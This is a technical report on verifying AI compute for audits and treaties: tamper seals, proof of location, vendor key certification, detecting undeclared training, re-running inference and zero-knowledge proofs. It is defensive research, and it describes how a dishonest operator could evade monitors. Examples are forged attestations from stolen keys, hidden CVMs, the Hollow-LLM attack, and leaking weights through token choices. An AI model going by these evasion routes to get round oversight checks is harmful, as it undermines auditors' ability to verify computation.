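Tamper evidence can be enough for proving what was computed. If a seal was intact in March and broken in June, the auditor can reject every report the machine signed in between and have the company repeat the tests. Tamper evidence is not enough for secrecy, because the company may already have copied the questions by the time the auditor finds the broken seal.

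The seal has to enclose the processor, its memory and the connection between them. The TEE.fail device sat on that connection, so a seal on the processor alone would have stayed intact, while a seal on the server case would have shown the intrusion.

Inspectors can't examine every server, so Baker and colleagues suggest random samples. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers and inspectors check 300. If the company has tampered with 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

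1 − (1 − 100/10,000)^300 ≈ 95%

If the company has tampered with only one server, the chance that the sample includes it falls to 300/10,000, or 3%. Tampering with one server is enough to steal a signing key, and a safety test may need only one server. The auditor should require every report to identify its chip, and should inspect the machine that signed an important result instead of relying on a random sample.

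O'Gara and colleagues prefer to prevent tampering, because inspections can't check everything. They describe cases lined with a mesh that detects drilling, and cases filled with radio waves whose reflections change if someone makes a hole. The hardware could respond by deleting the key it needs to start up, or by igniting a thin reactive layer that destroys the chip.

Most research on such protection has focused on smart cards and other low-power chips. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its case has to release heat while still keeping probes out. False alarms would also be expensive. If each of 10,000 servers had one false alarm every ten years, the company would have to deal with almost three a day.

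Protection that relies on electricity also needs a battery while the server is in transit. One alternative is to derive the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the case, so that the key can't be recovered if the case is damaged.

For most audits, tamper evidence seems a better starting point than tamper-proofing. Tamper-proofing is worthwhile mainly when the owner's machine must hold something the owner is not allowed to see.

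### Proving where the machine is

An Intel or AMD attestation does not reveal where the chip is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the review from Ritual, gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. Anyone can run that firmware on a server in a basement, and the resulting TDX attestation looks just like one from Google's data centre, because Google signs no statement that ties the processor to its premises. Microsoft's Azure certifies that a machine runs in its cloud, and AWS signs the whole attestation itself.

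Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to close this gap. It ties a CVM's attestation to evidence from a TPM, the separate security chip described earlier, which has a certificate from the cloud provider. They built a prototype on a Google Cloud server where the tenant installs the hypervisor, so even the hypervisor may be hostile:

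1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software, including the program that provides a virtual TPM. It records the measurements in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
3. The CVM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own attestation.
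4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives both the CVM's attestation and the TPM evidence. It follows one certificate chain to Intel and the other to the cloud provider.
5. The verifier checks the nonce and the hash, and confirms that both reports describe the same startup of the CVM.

The main attack DCEA has to stop is a relay, in which an attacker runs the CVM at home and forwards its TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. The reports won't match if the attacker's CVM specifies a different virtual TPM key or started differently. But identical measurements don't prove that both reports came from one machine, because two servers with the same software produce the same values. The provider's certificate is needed to identify the physical TPM, and the approved host software presumably also has to refuse requests made on behalf of CVMs running elsewhere.

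In an ordinary rented CVM, the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, so the verifier has to trust the provider for those too. DCEA does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which has no registers for software that loads after launch.

Rezabek and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot forge Intel's signature. But an attacker who has stolen an Intel key from a server at home could apparently request TPM evidence from an honest cloud server and forge an Intel report to match. The verifier can prevent this by also checking that the processor named in the report belongs to the cloud provider.

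In the simplest check, the provider signs a list of the identifiers of the processors in its data centres. *Mind the Gap*, an article from Flashbots, the blockchain company where several of DCEA's designers work, gives this as one possible form of "proof of cloud". Such a list is easy to use, but it becomes misleading if the provider sells a server and forgets to remove its processors from the list.

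Intel's **Platform Ownership Endorsement** works better when servers are sold. Each processor has a permanent identifier, and the server generates a second, resettable one when it first starts. The provider records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys, and Intel signs a statement linking the permanent identifiers of a server's processors to the server's resettable one. The provider then signs a token to attest that it owns the server.

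An attestation includes the resettable identifier, so the verifier can look for the matching token. The provider resets the identifier before selling the server, so the old token no longer applies. Flashbots notes that a matching token shows who owns the hardware but not whether the hypervisor is in an approved state. According to the Ritual review, any hosting company could sign such tokens, but the scheme is voluntary and Intel had not yet released the tools for it.

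O'Gara and colleagues discuss a different method for AI chips, in which servers at known places send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within roughly

200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km

of the server. Measurements from several servers narrow down the region. If the owner delays the reply, the regulator can assume the worst. The owner can make a chip seem closer than it is by using a private cable or a satellite link that is faster than the internet route the regulator assumed. And if the owner can copy the chip's key, another chip can answer from the permitted place.

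Timed replies could help enforce an export rule, because that mainly requires knowing which country the machines are in. They are too imprecise to identify a building or show that it has guards. They also conflict with some developers' wish to disconnect their data centres from the internet.

| Evidence | Who vouches for the location or ownership | What the verifier learns | Weakness if the owner is dishonest |
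|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | The data centre's owner | The processor belongs to that owner | The owner writes the list |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The data centre's owner, with Intel confirming the processor's identity | The server currently belongs to that owner | The owner signs the token |
| DCEA | The data centre's owner, through the TPM's certificate | The CVM runs on the owner's hardware with approved host software | The owner can certify a TPM anywhere and open the server |
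| Timed replies | Whoever runs the reference servers | The chip is in a certain region | The owner may copy the chip's key |

The first three methods assume that the data centre's owner is neutral. Rezabek and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and revenue from carrying out a physical attack than it could gain. This is reasonable for rented machines, but an AI company that owns its data centre would be vouching for itself.

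Rezabek and colleagues suggest that another authority could certify hardware on a company's own premises, using tamper-evident cases and records of any intrusion. In an audit, inspectors could seal each server and issue the certificate for its TPM themselves. Proof of location would then depend on the seals discussed above.

### Why the auditor needs named machines

Anonymous attestation, such as the group signatures in Intel's older scheme, protects the owner of a home computer from services that might track it. In an audit, however, the auditor needs to identify the owner. If the attestation report hides the chip's identity, the auditor can't look the chip up on a list, match it to a sealed server, or notice that one stolen key signed many reports.

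Location evidence raises a similar conflict. The certificates of virtual TPMs often reveal the cloud region, which a company may want to keep private. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that the CVM could compare the two reports itself and release only a yes or no. It could also give a zero-knowledge proof that its certificate comes from an approved provider without revealing which one. That is enough for a user who wants to know that a reputable data centre will process the prompt, but it wouldn't let an auditor count the machines.

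A chip could use a pseudonym that stays the same for one auditor and differs for everyone else. The auditor could then spot repeated reports but couldn't send an inspector to the right server. Giving the auditor the real identities in confidence is simpler. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns AI hardware less sensitive than information about its use, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

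### Whoever certifies the keys can do without the chip

Gloria Z points out that a forger who can certify keys does not need a chip. Someone with access to the vendor's certification system could create a key on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a new processor, and use it to sign a report that the company's model passed its safety test.

A forger who can invent a new processor for every report could do more damage than one with a key stolen from a single chip. Looking for repeated identifiers would not expose the forgeries, so the verifier would need an independent record of which chips exist.

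A government might force a chip vendor to hand over its signing keys. The Ritual review argues that the US government could do this with a national security letter, which demands records and forbids the recipient to reveal the demand. It says that over 11,000 of these letters were issued in 2023. The review acknowledges that its argument is speculative, since it assumes that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell.

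To read a user's prompts, a government would need both a false certificate from the vendor and access to the data, for example through the cloud provider. A dishonest prover may need only the false certificate, because the prover itself delivers the report to the auditor.

Moving the audit to a neutral site would still leave it dependent on trust in the hardware suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that rival states both trust. The states would need confidence that none of the many suppliers, such as NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had built in a weakness, and gaining that confidence might take years of collaboration.

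One option is to require signatures from several vendors that answer to different governments. But O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the supply of AI chips. A second vendor might therefore supply only a small security chip beside the AI chip, and that chip can attest only to what it can observe.

The parties could also control the root of certification jointly. Inspectors from both sides would watch each chip create its key, and a certificate would be valid only if both sides had signed it. Neither side could then certify a nonexistent chip on its own. For existing hardware, the parties could sign a shared list of the public keys of chips they have inspected. Joint certification would not reveal a hidden flaw that lets the chip's designer predict its keys, and it would not stop an owner from extracting a key later.

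Open chip designs make hidden flaws easier to find. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish designs for the part of a chip that stores keys and checks the first software to load. Gloria Z reports that some open designs are already in commercial products, such as Chromebooks. Open processors are far slower than AI chips and can't replace them, but an AI chip could include an open security component. Baker and colleagues warn that the verifier would have to confirm that this component controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

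A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could take a random sample of chips, remove their layers one at a time, scan each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the scans with the published design. Inspectors might also have to scan the memory that holds the first firmware the chip runs, because malicious firmware could report a false measurement of itself.

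A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so inspectors might scan only the security component, or work on different layers of several identical chips at once. Scanning destroys the chips. By the same calculation as for the servers, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip if 1% of all chips were altered. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so the sample would cost $9 million, which is affordable for a treaty between large states. Even if the chips match the published design perfectly, the design itself could contain a backdoor.

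Joint certification seems the most useful of these measures to start with, because it blocks the easiest forgery and doesn't require a new chip. Open designs and factory inspections will take longer, and they address a harder attack, in which the vendor sabotages the hardware itself.

### Whether commercial products can grow into treaty verification

In June 2026, during a fellowship with the AI safety organisation MIRI, Gloria Z argued for building on commercial products. An auditor could run the same attestation check that private AI services already build into users' devices. The measured software could also require every request to pass a safety filter, without showing anyone the user's messages.

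Companies build these services because customers want privacy, so governments would not have to make them build a separate system. Gloria Z hopes that verification could become a checklist on top of existing infrastructure. The alternatives are less practical for now, because zero-knowledge proofs slow down a model by several orders of magnitude and new chips take years to develop. O'Gara and colleagues also favour methods that work with existing hardware, because the number of chips without special monitoring features keeps growing.

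The main objection, which Gloria Z also raises, is that a company gains little by defending its product against states, because most customers will never know whether the product could withstand an attack by a national laboratory. Gloria Z expects attackers to look first for neglect, such as old software, ignored revocations, and checks that no longer compute the hash they are supposed to compare.

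Baker and colleagues give evidence for this objection. A hardware security expert told them that it is "very difficult" to convince chip companies to give up performance for security. The experts they interviewed often recommended a dedicated security processor, but NVIDIA's GPUs handle security on a processor that also has other jobs. Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical ones in hardware, and a state that expects a military advantage would surely pay more.

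Hardware mistakes are also expensive to correct. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data centre GPUs in 2023. Replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They conclude that, without a major effort, the security features built into AI chips will probably still have flaws that let owners bypass them.

Commercial and treaty uses are more alike in one respect than this objection suggests. Apple, Google and Meta promise to lock themselves out of machines they run, so their users already treat the owner as a possible adversary. But these companies want the protection to work because their reputations depend on it, while a company or state that wants to hide a violation would want it to fail.

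Export rules might give vendors another reason to invest. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if chips could reliably prove their location, governments might be less inclined to extend export controls to more countries, and vendors could keep selling there. They add that governments would probably need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls.

Gloria Z is probably right about the software. Reproducible builds, transparency logs and tools for checking attestations are useful to users and auditors, and companies have a reason to maintain them. The market is much less likely to produce sealed servers, jointly certified keys or inspected factories, so governments would have to require or pay for those.

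A domestic regulator could start sooner, using commercial TEEs together with seals and named chips to check a company that fears getting caught. Rival states should not rely on today's chips to check each other. Baker and colleagues think chips secure enough for that may be feasible in the longer term, after states have begun with methods that are ready sooner, such as protected channels for whistleblowers.

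## Finding undeclared work and cross-checking attested results

Seals, named chips and jointly certified keys make an attestation more believable, but it still covers only one TEE. Gloria Z points out that a machine's hypervisor can start a second CVM that runs a different model or skips all monitoring. The attested CVM cannot detect this because it cannot read the second CVM's memory. The auditor cannot look inside the second CVM either.

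A company could use an unreported second CVM to break a limit on AI training that it obeys in every attested TEE on the same machine, though the second CVM would not endanger a user's private prompt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that European, American and British rules for large training runs have all relied on companies to report their own computing, without an independent technical check that the figures were right or that companies had disclosed every relevant run.

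### Accurate, rule-abiding and complete

Suppose the company in the running case declares that its data centre, with 10,000 GPUs, only serves approved models. It keeps a log in which each entry names a machine, a time and a model, with hashes of the input and output. Gloria Z asks for different things from such a log:

- **Accuracy:** each entry describes what really ran. The company might name the wrong model, or overstate how much computing a job needed.
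- **Adherence to the rules:** each declared job is a permitted one, such as an approved model behind the required safety filter.
- **Completeness:** no relevant computation took place outside the declared jobs.

Attestation can support the first two claims. A signature on a declared job is not evidence of completeness, because completeness depends on what else the hardware did.

A complete check must also cover sites that the auditor doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues distinguish the unexplained use of known data centres from hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of chips. Attestation can't help with hidden sites, because nobody knows to ask their chips for a report. To find them, Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, and Ansari mentions infrared images that reveal a data centre's heat.

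Even in a known data centre, the auditor has little room for error. In Gloria Z's example, each of the 10,000 GPUs performs 10^15 operations a second and the company hides 1% of that capacity:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations a second

10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

A treaty proposed by MIRI sets its strict threshold at 10^24 operations. Real training doesn't use chips at full speed, so at 40% efficiency the hidden job would take about 290 days. But to rule out 10^24 hidden operations in a year with chips running at full speed, an auditor would have to account for all but 0.3% of the data centre's capacity. With 100,000 GPUs, the auditor would have to account for all but 0.03%.

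### Ways to bound hidden work

**Attesting every chip.** The auditor could require all 10,000 GPUs to attest that they run approved software. This rules out an unreported CVM with its own GPU, as long as the approved software prevents other software from using the same GPU and the auditor asks for fresh attestations at unpredictable times, so that the company can't load the approved software just for the check. The method misses any chip that is not on the auditor's list. It also fails if the company has stolen a signing key, because the company can then forge a compliant report for a GPU that is doing something else.

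**Usage counters.** NVIDIA's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. An auditor could compare these totals with what the declared jobs should have needed, which would expose a GPU that did far more work than the company declared. Ansari considers this the weakest form of metering against a hostile owner, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

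Future chips could have counters that are harder to falsify. One proposal spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Together, the blocks would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another proposal puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a separate processor that monitors all instructions and data going in and out. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such metering, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread.

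Counters can also leak secrets. If a program does an extra multiplication only when a secret bit is 1, a precise counter reveals the bit. Gloria Z cites CounterSEVeillance, a set of attacks that exploit this kind of leak. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design for confidential inference therefore turns off the accelerator's counters, which removes evidence an auditor would want. One compromise is to release only coarse totals, such as one number an hour, but this makes a small hidden job harder to find.

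**Power measurement.** Power meters sit outside the chip, so a stolen signing key does not affect them. Large training runs draw a lot of power for a long time. Training the language model BLOOM, for example, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. Classifiers that combine power, network and processor data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for detection by power alone.

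Undeclared work on 1% of a cluster's GPUs is hard to detect with a power meter. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs drawing 700 watts each, that work would account for 70 of the 7,000 kilowatts, which ordinary changes in load could easily mask.

Baker and colleagues would use such sensors to estimate how much computing the data centre did, then check that the declared jobs add up to that amount. The auditor has to know how efficiently each job should run. If the company says that its software uses 35% of the chips' capacity when it could reach 40%, the company could hide a substantial job in the difference.

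**Network measurement.** GPUs that train a large model together exchange data constantly. Baker and colleagues propose tapping the connections between chips to compare this traffic with the declared jobs. They think some versions would work with existing hardware. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections so that each chip can communicate only with its declared partners, which could also limit how many chips work on one job. These measures make it hard to combine small amounts of spare capacity into one large training run. They don't catch a job that fits on a single server, such as work on an unapproved model of moderate size.

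A gateway could record all traffic in and out of the data centre. Gloria Z describes a scheme in which the auditor picks encrypted packets from this record at random. For each packet, the company has to show that it had already declared the job the packet belongs to, and then rerun that job. This can expose an answer that the company served but never declared. But the gateway does not record work that stays inside the data centre, such as training on data that arrived long ago. Someone can also hide a message in permitted traffic, for instance in the choice of words in a model's answers.

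**Timed memory challenges.** The auditor can test whether a GPU's memory holds the approved weights by setting a short deadline for a calculation that uses them. For example, a GPU that reads its own memory at 3,000 gigabytes a second can read 60 gigabytes of weights in 0.02 seconds. Fetching them from elsewhere at 60 gigabytes a second would take one second and miss the deadline. Weights that nearly fill the memory leave little room for another model. But the company can still swap in other data between challenges, or use the approved weights for a forbidden purpose.

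### Re-running a random sample

To check accuracy, the auditor can repeat some of the declared jobs and compare the results. The company has to commit to its declarations before the auditor chooses which jobs to repeat, because otherwise it could declare only those jobs honestly. If 1% of the declarations are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, as with the sealed servers. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 is enough whether it lists a hundred thousand jobs or a billion. If only 0.1% are false, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

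A sample of declared jobs cannot include a job that the company never declared, so a company that accurately logs a billion answers but hides one training run will pass every check of that sample. Sampling from the gateway's record instead of the company's log can find undeclared jobs, but only those that sent something through the gateway.

Re-running a job also requires the weights, the prompt and the random seed, and the auditor may not be allowed to see any of them. Gloria Z suggests repeating the job in a second CVM set up like the original. The second TEE must then also provide confidentiality, hiding the company's weights and the users' prompts from whoever runs it.

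### Why honest results differ

A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. GPUs add up thousands of products at a time, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests they process together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

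Their own method tolerates small differences but leaves little room for cheating. Many servers choose each token by computing

score = logit + T × noise

where the logit is the model's preference for a token, T is the temperature, and the noise comes from a random seed. The token with the highest score wins. A verifier with the same weights and seed can calculate the same noise. It feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again, and computes for each position

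gap = score of the verifier's token − score of the claimed token

The gap is zero if the tokens match, usually small if they differ because of rounding, and usually larger if the provider used another model or seed. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model stored at 4 bits per weight from the proper version almost perfectly. A variant that compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal values needed only two tokens. However, those snapshots show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Small changes are harder to catch. When honest servers used a mix of GPU types, the method struggled to tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

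An attacker can hide messages in the mismatches that a verifier tolerates. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who controls the server and leaks the weights through the choice of tokens. One freely chosen token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries up to log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits. If 2% of tokens could be anything, 1,000 tokens would leak up to 340 bits. Checking the size of the gap reduces this a lot, because rounding normally leaves only two or three plausible tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds up the evidence over many tokens, since an attacker may leave too little evidence in any single token. On four models, its method detected every leak by an attacker who did not know the seed.

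Exact comparison of results may be possible. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got bit-identical results from ordinary software when the GPU type, software versions, number format, way of splitting the model across GPUs, and batch size (the number of requests the server processes together) were all the same. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software adds numbers in whatever order the GPU's threads finish. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the company would have to record one extra number for each pass through the model.

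The verifier does not need the same GPU either. Cankaya reproduced the results of several NVIDIA GPUs on a CPU, including one full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. *Hawkeye* (2026) also aims to let an auditor repeat GPU work on a CPU.

Exact results can also help an auditor detect an unreported request that a company has added to a batch. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests in a batch never affected a request's result, but their number often changed its rounding, so a false batch size can show up when the auditor repeats the job. However, batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens the batch size stopped making a difference while the model read the prompt. The company could hide extra requests in those cases. Some developers, including DeepSeek, now use software whose results do not depend on the batch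 size, which makes re-running simpler but removes this way of detecting hidden work.

### Zero-knowledge proofs instead of a TEE

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that a model with specific weights gave a particular answer without revealing the weights or relying on a chip's signature. The company rewrites the computation as equations over whole numbers and commits to the weights and all the intermediate values. Random challenges then test whether the values satisfy the equations, and a false computation will almost certainly fail.

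Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but creating one takes much more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons, including that the arithmetic doesn't suit AI chips and that the proof has to cover every intermediate value, which for a fine-tuning step takes up far more memory than the model itself. In a test described in *zkComposer* (2026), zkGPT needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the same machine had generated in 0.095 seconds, or about 1,560 times as long.

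Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times per parameter per token of 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM (2024), 0.56 for FlashProve (2026), and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, Sable needs about 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Part of the speedup comes from a better GPU, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time for a 400-billion-parameter model as an ordinary server needs to read the prompt.

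The highest speed in Xia and colleagues' survey is 53 tokens a second, which the company Attestable reports for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 on one H100. That speed is for one request at a time, so it does not measure the overhead on a server answering many users at once.

Proofs of training are further from practical use. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent policy analyses describe such proofs as promising but impractical for the largest training runs.

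Some designs save work by proving only a few randomly chosen parts of each computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied this to Llama-2-70B. One inference took 13.9 hours, of which 13.5 went into running a whole-number version of the model, and verification took 46 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values of a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on Llama-2-7B. In exchange, the method's security depends partly on measurements of how much internal values differ between models.

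Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, checks samples of what the provider's ordinary software computed, rather than a whole-number copy. For a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, generating a proof takes roughly 100 times as long as generating the answer, so Song suggests proving about 1% of answers. With the default settings, a proof can pass even if just under half of the computation is wrong, so it can expose a provider that swaps the whole model, but not one that replaces 49% of the tokens in every answer.

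The alternatives compare as follows for a company that wants to prove how it produced an answer:

| | TEE | Full zero-knowledge proof | Re-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 2.9% to 15.4% of throughput on an H100 | About 72 times the prompt-reading time for a 400-billion-parameter model | Almost nothing for the company; the verifier repeats the jobs it samples |
| What the verifier relies on | The vendor's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attack | Cryptography and correct proving software | The verifier's own machine and a correct reference model |
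| Who can check | Anyone who trusts the vendor | Anyone | Someone with the weights, prompt and seed |
| Does it reveal undeclared work? | No | No | No |

The TEE overheads in the table are figures Song cites for 64 simultaneous requests and for a single request. For large models, a TEE still adds far less overhead than a full proof. A proof is the better choice if the verifier distrusts every chip vendor and needs to check only a few important answers.

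A proof also doesn't establish that the company declared all its work, because it shows that the company has a valid record of the computation but not which GPU did what. Song describes an attack, Hollow-LLM, that makes this worse. If the verifier knows a model's size but not its weights, the company can fill most of the model with zeros, skip the corresponding work, and still produce a valid proof. The company could then declare a large job, do a small one, and secretly use the remaining capacity.

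### Slalom, with and without privacy

Few projects have measured the same system with and without secrecy. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) did so in *Slalom*, before GPUs had their own TEEs. They wanted a program in an Intel SGX enclave to use a fast but untrusted GPU.

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices. Slalom sends the multiplications to the GPU, checks each result inside the enclave, and does the remaining small steps there too. The check, published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977, is much cheaper than repeating the multiplication. If the GPU returns C as the product of A and B, the enclave picks a random vector s and tests whether

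C s = A (B s)

Multiplying an n × n matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, so the test needs 3n², compared with n³ for the ordinary method. For n = 2,048, that is about 13 million multiplications instead of 8.6 billion.

To see why the test works, suppose one entry of C is wrong by d. The two sides then differ by d times one of the random numbers in s, so the test misses the error only if that number is zero. If each entry of s can take k values, any wrong product passes with probability at most 1/k. Slalom uses about a million values and repeats the test, which lowers the chance to about one in a trillion for each layer. For a network with 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong result from the GPU is less than one in 22 billion.

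To hide the input x as well, the enclave adds a random mask r before sending it. Matrix multiplication is linear, so

f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

and the enclave can recover f(x) by subtracting f(r), which it computed in advance. It has to use a new mask every time. The table shows how much faster Slalom was than running the whole network inside the enclave.

| Image classifier | Results checked | Results checked and input hidden |
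|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet (modified version) | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
| ResNet models | 6.6 to 14.4 times | 4.4 to 9.0 times |

Hiding the input therefore removed about half of the gain on VGG16, and somewhat less than half on the other models. The ResNet figures with a hidden input come from a preliminary implementation. Neither version hides the weights from the machine's host.

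The fastest version without privacy still depends on keeping s secret from the host. For the VGG16 result, the enclave chose s in advance, stored the product of s and the weights, and reused both for later inputs. A host that knew s could construct a wrong answer that passes the test. A transparent enclave would therefore have to draw a new s after the GPU returns each result, which is slower.

GPUs with their own TEEs have since made splitting the work mostly unnecessary. They also cover training, which Tramèr and Boneh left open because the weights change at every step, making the precomputed values unusable. But randomised checks of matrix products have become central to zero-knowledge proofs. According to Xia and colleagues, most proof systems for large models use the sumcheck protocol, which tests long sums with a series of random challenges.

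Freivalds' check could also help an auditor who trusts a CPU's TEE but not the GPU's attestation. But the check needs exact arithmetic, so Slalom converted its networks to whole numbers, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A company using this approach would have to serve the same converted model.

In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) find that a method for keeping a user's request private from the provider can also verify the answer with little overhead. This is plausible because a provider that can't read a request will find it harder to tell a test from a real question.

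### When a forged attestation is not enough

Suppose the company has used an attack like TEE.fail to steal a signing key from one of its own servers. If the auditor relies on attestation alone, the company can now claim anything. The auditor can make the key much less useful by combining checks:

1. The auditor keeps a list of the company's chips and inspects the seals on their servers.
2. The company commits every declared job to an outside log before the auditor draws a sample.
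3. A gateway that the company cannot alter records all traffic.
4. The auditor samples from both the log and the gateway's record, and repeats those jobs on hardware that the company does not control.
5. The auditor compares the total amount of declared work with the power and network measurements.

| What the company does with the stolen key | What can expose it | How the company might still escape |
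|---|---|---|
| Names the approved model when another one answered | Re-running a sample | Substitute so rarely that the sample misses it |
| Signs reports for GPUs that don't exist | The list of chips, inspections and memory challenges | Find real GPUs to answer the challenges |
| Serves an answer and leaves it out of the log | Sampling from the gateway's record | Use a hidden connection, or hide the answer in permitted traffic |
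| Reports a GPU as busy with approved work while it trains a secret model | Power and network measurements, compared with the declared work | Keep the secret job within the measurement error |

As with using several types of TEE, combining these checks helps only to the extent that they are independent. Counter readings add nothing if the chip signs them with the stolen key. The same is true of a power meter that the company calibrates, or a re-run on another of the company's servers.

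An auditor who combines these checks can make it hard to lie about declared jobs and can force undeclared work to be small, slow and cut off from the outside. The auditor can't reduce the hidden work to zero, because the measurements have errors. Gloria Z considers it extremely difficult to bound hidden work tightly enough and says there is no settled design for doing so. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, but expect owners to be able to get around the technical checks until much more research and testing has been done. Nobody has yet shown that an auditor could account for 99.7% of a working data centre.

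### When no secret is involved

If the auditor is allowed to see the weights, the prompts and the random seed, a TEE is often unnecessary, because the auditor can repeat the job on a trusted machine. Karvonen and colleagues used this method on companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model. They asked for answers at temperature zero, where the seed doesn't matter, and checked them against their own copy of the model.

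Customers can also test the answers statistically, without the provider's help. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers that did not fit the published weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a similar audit that uses only the returned text. These tests are weaker than re-running with a known seed. Song notes that one of them fails when the provider uses another model for 20% or fewer of the answers.

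A TEE can still be worth using for public data when a job takes too much computing to repeat. An auditor can easily regenerate 300 answers from an open model, but repeating a training run could take months and thousands of GPUs. Attestation during the run would take far less computing, provided the auditor has good reason to think the owner didn't tamper with the machines.
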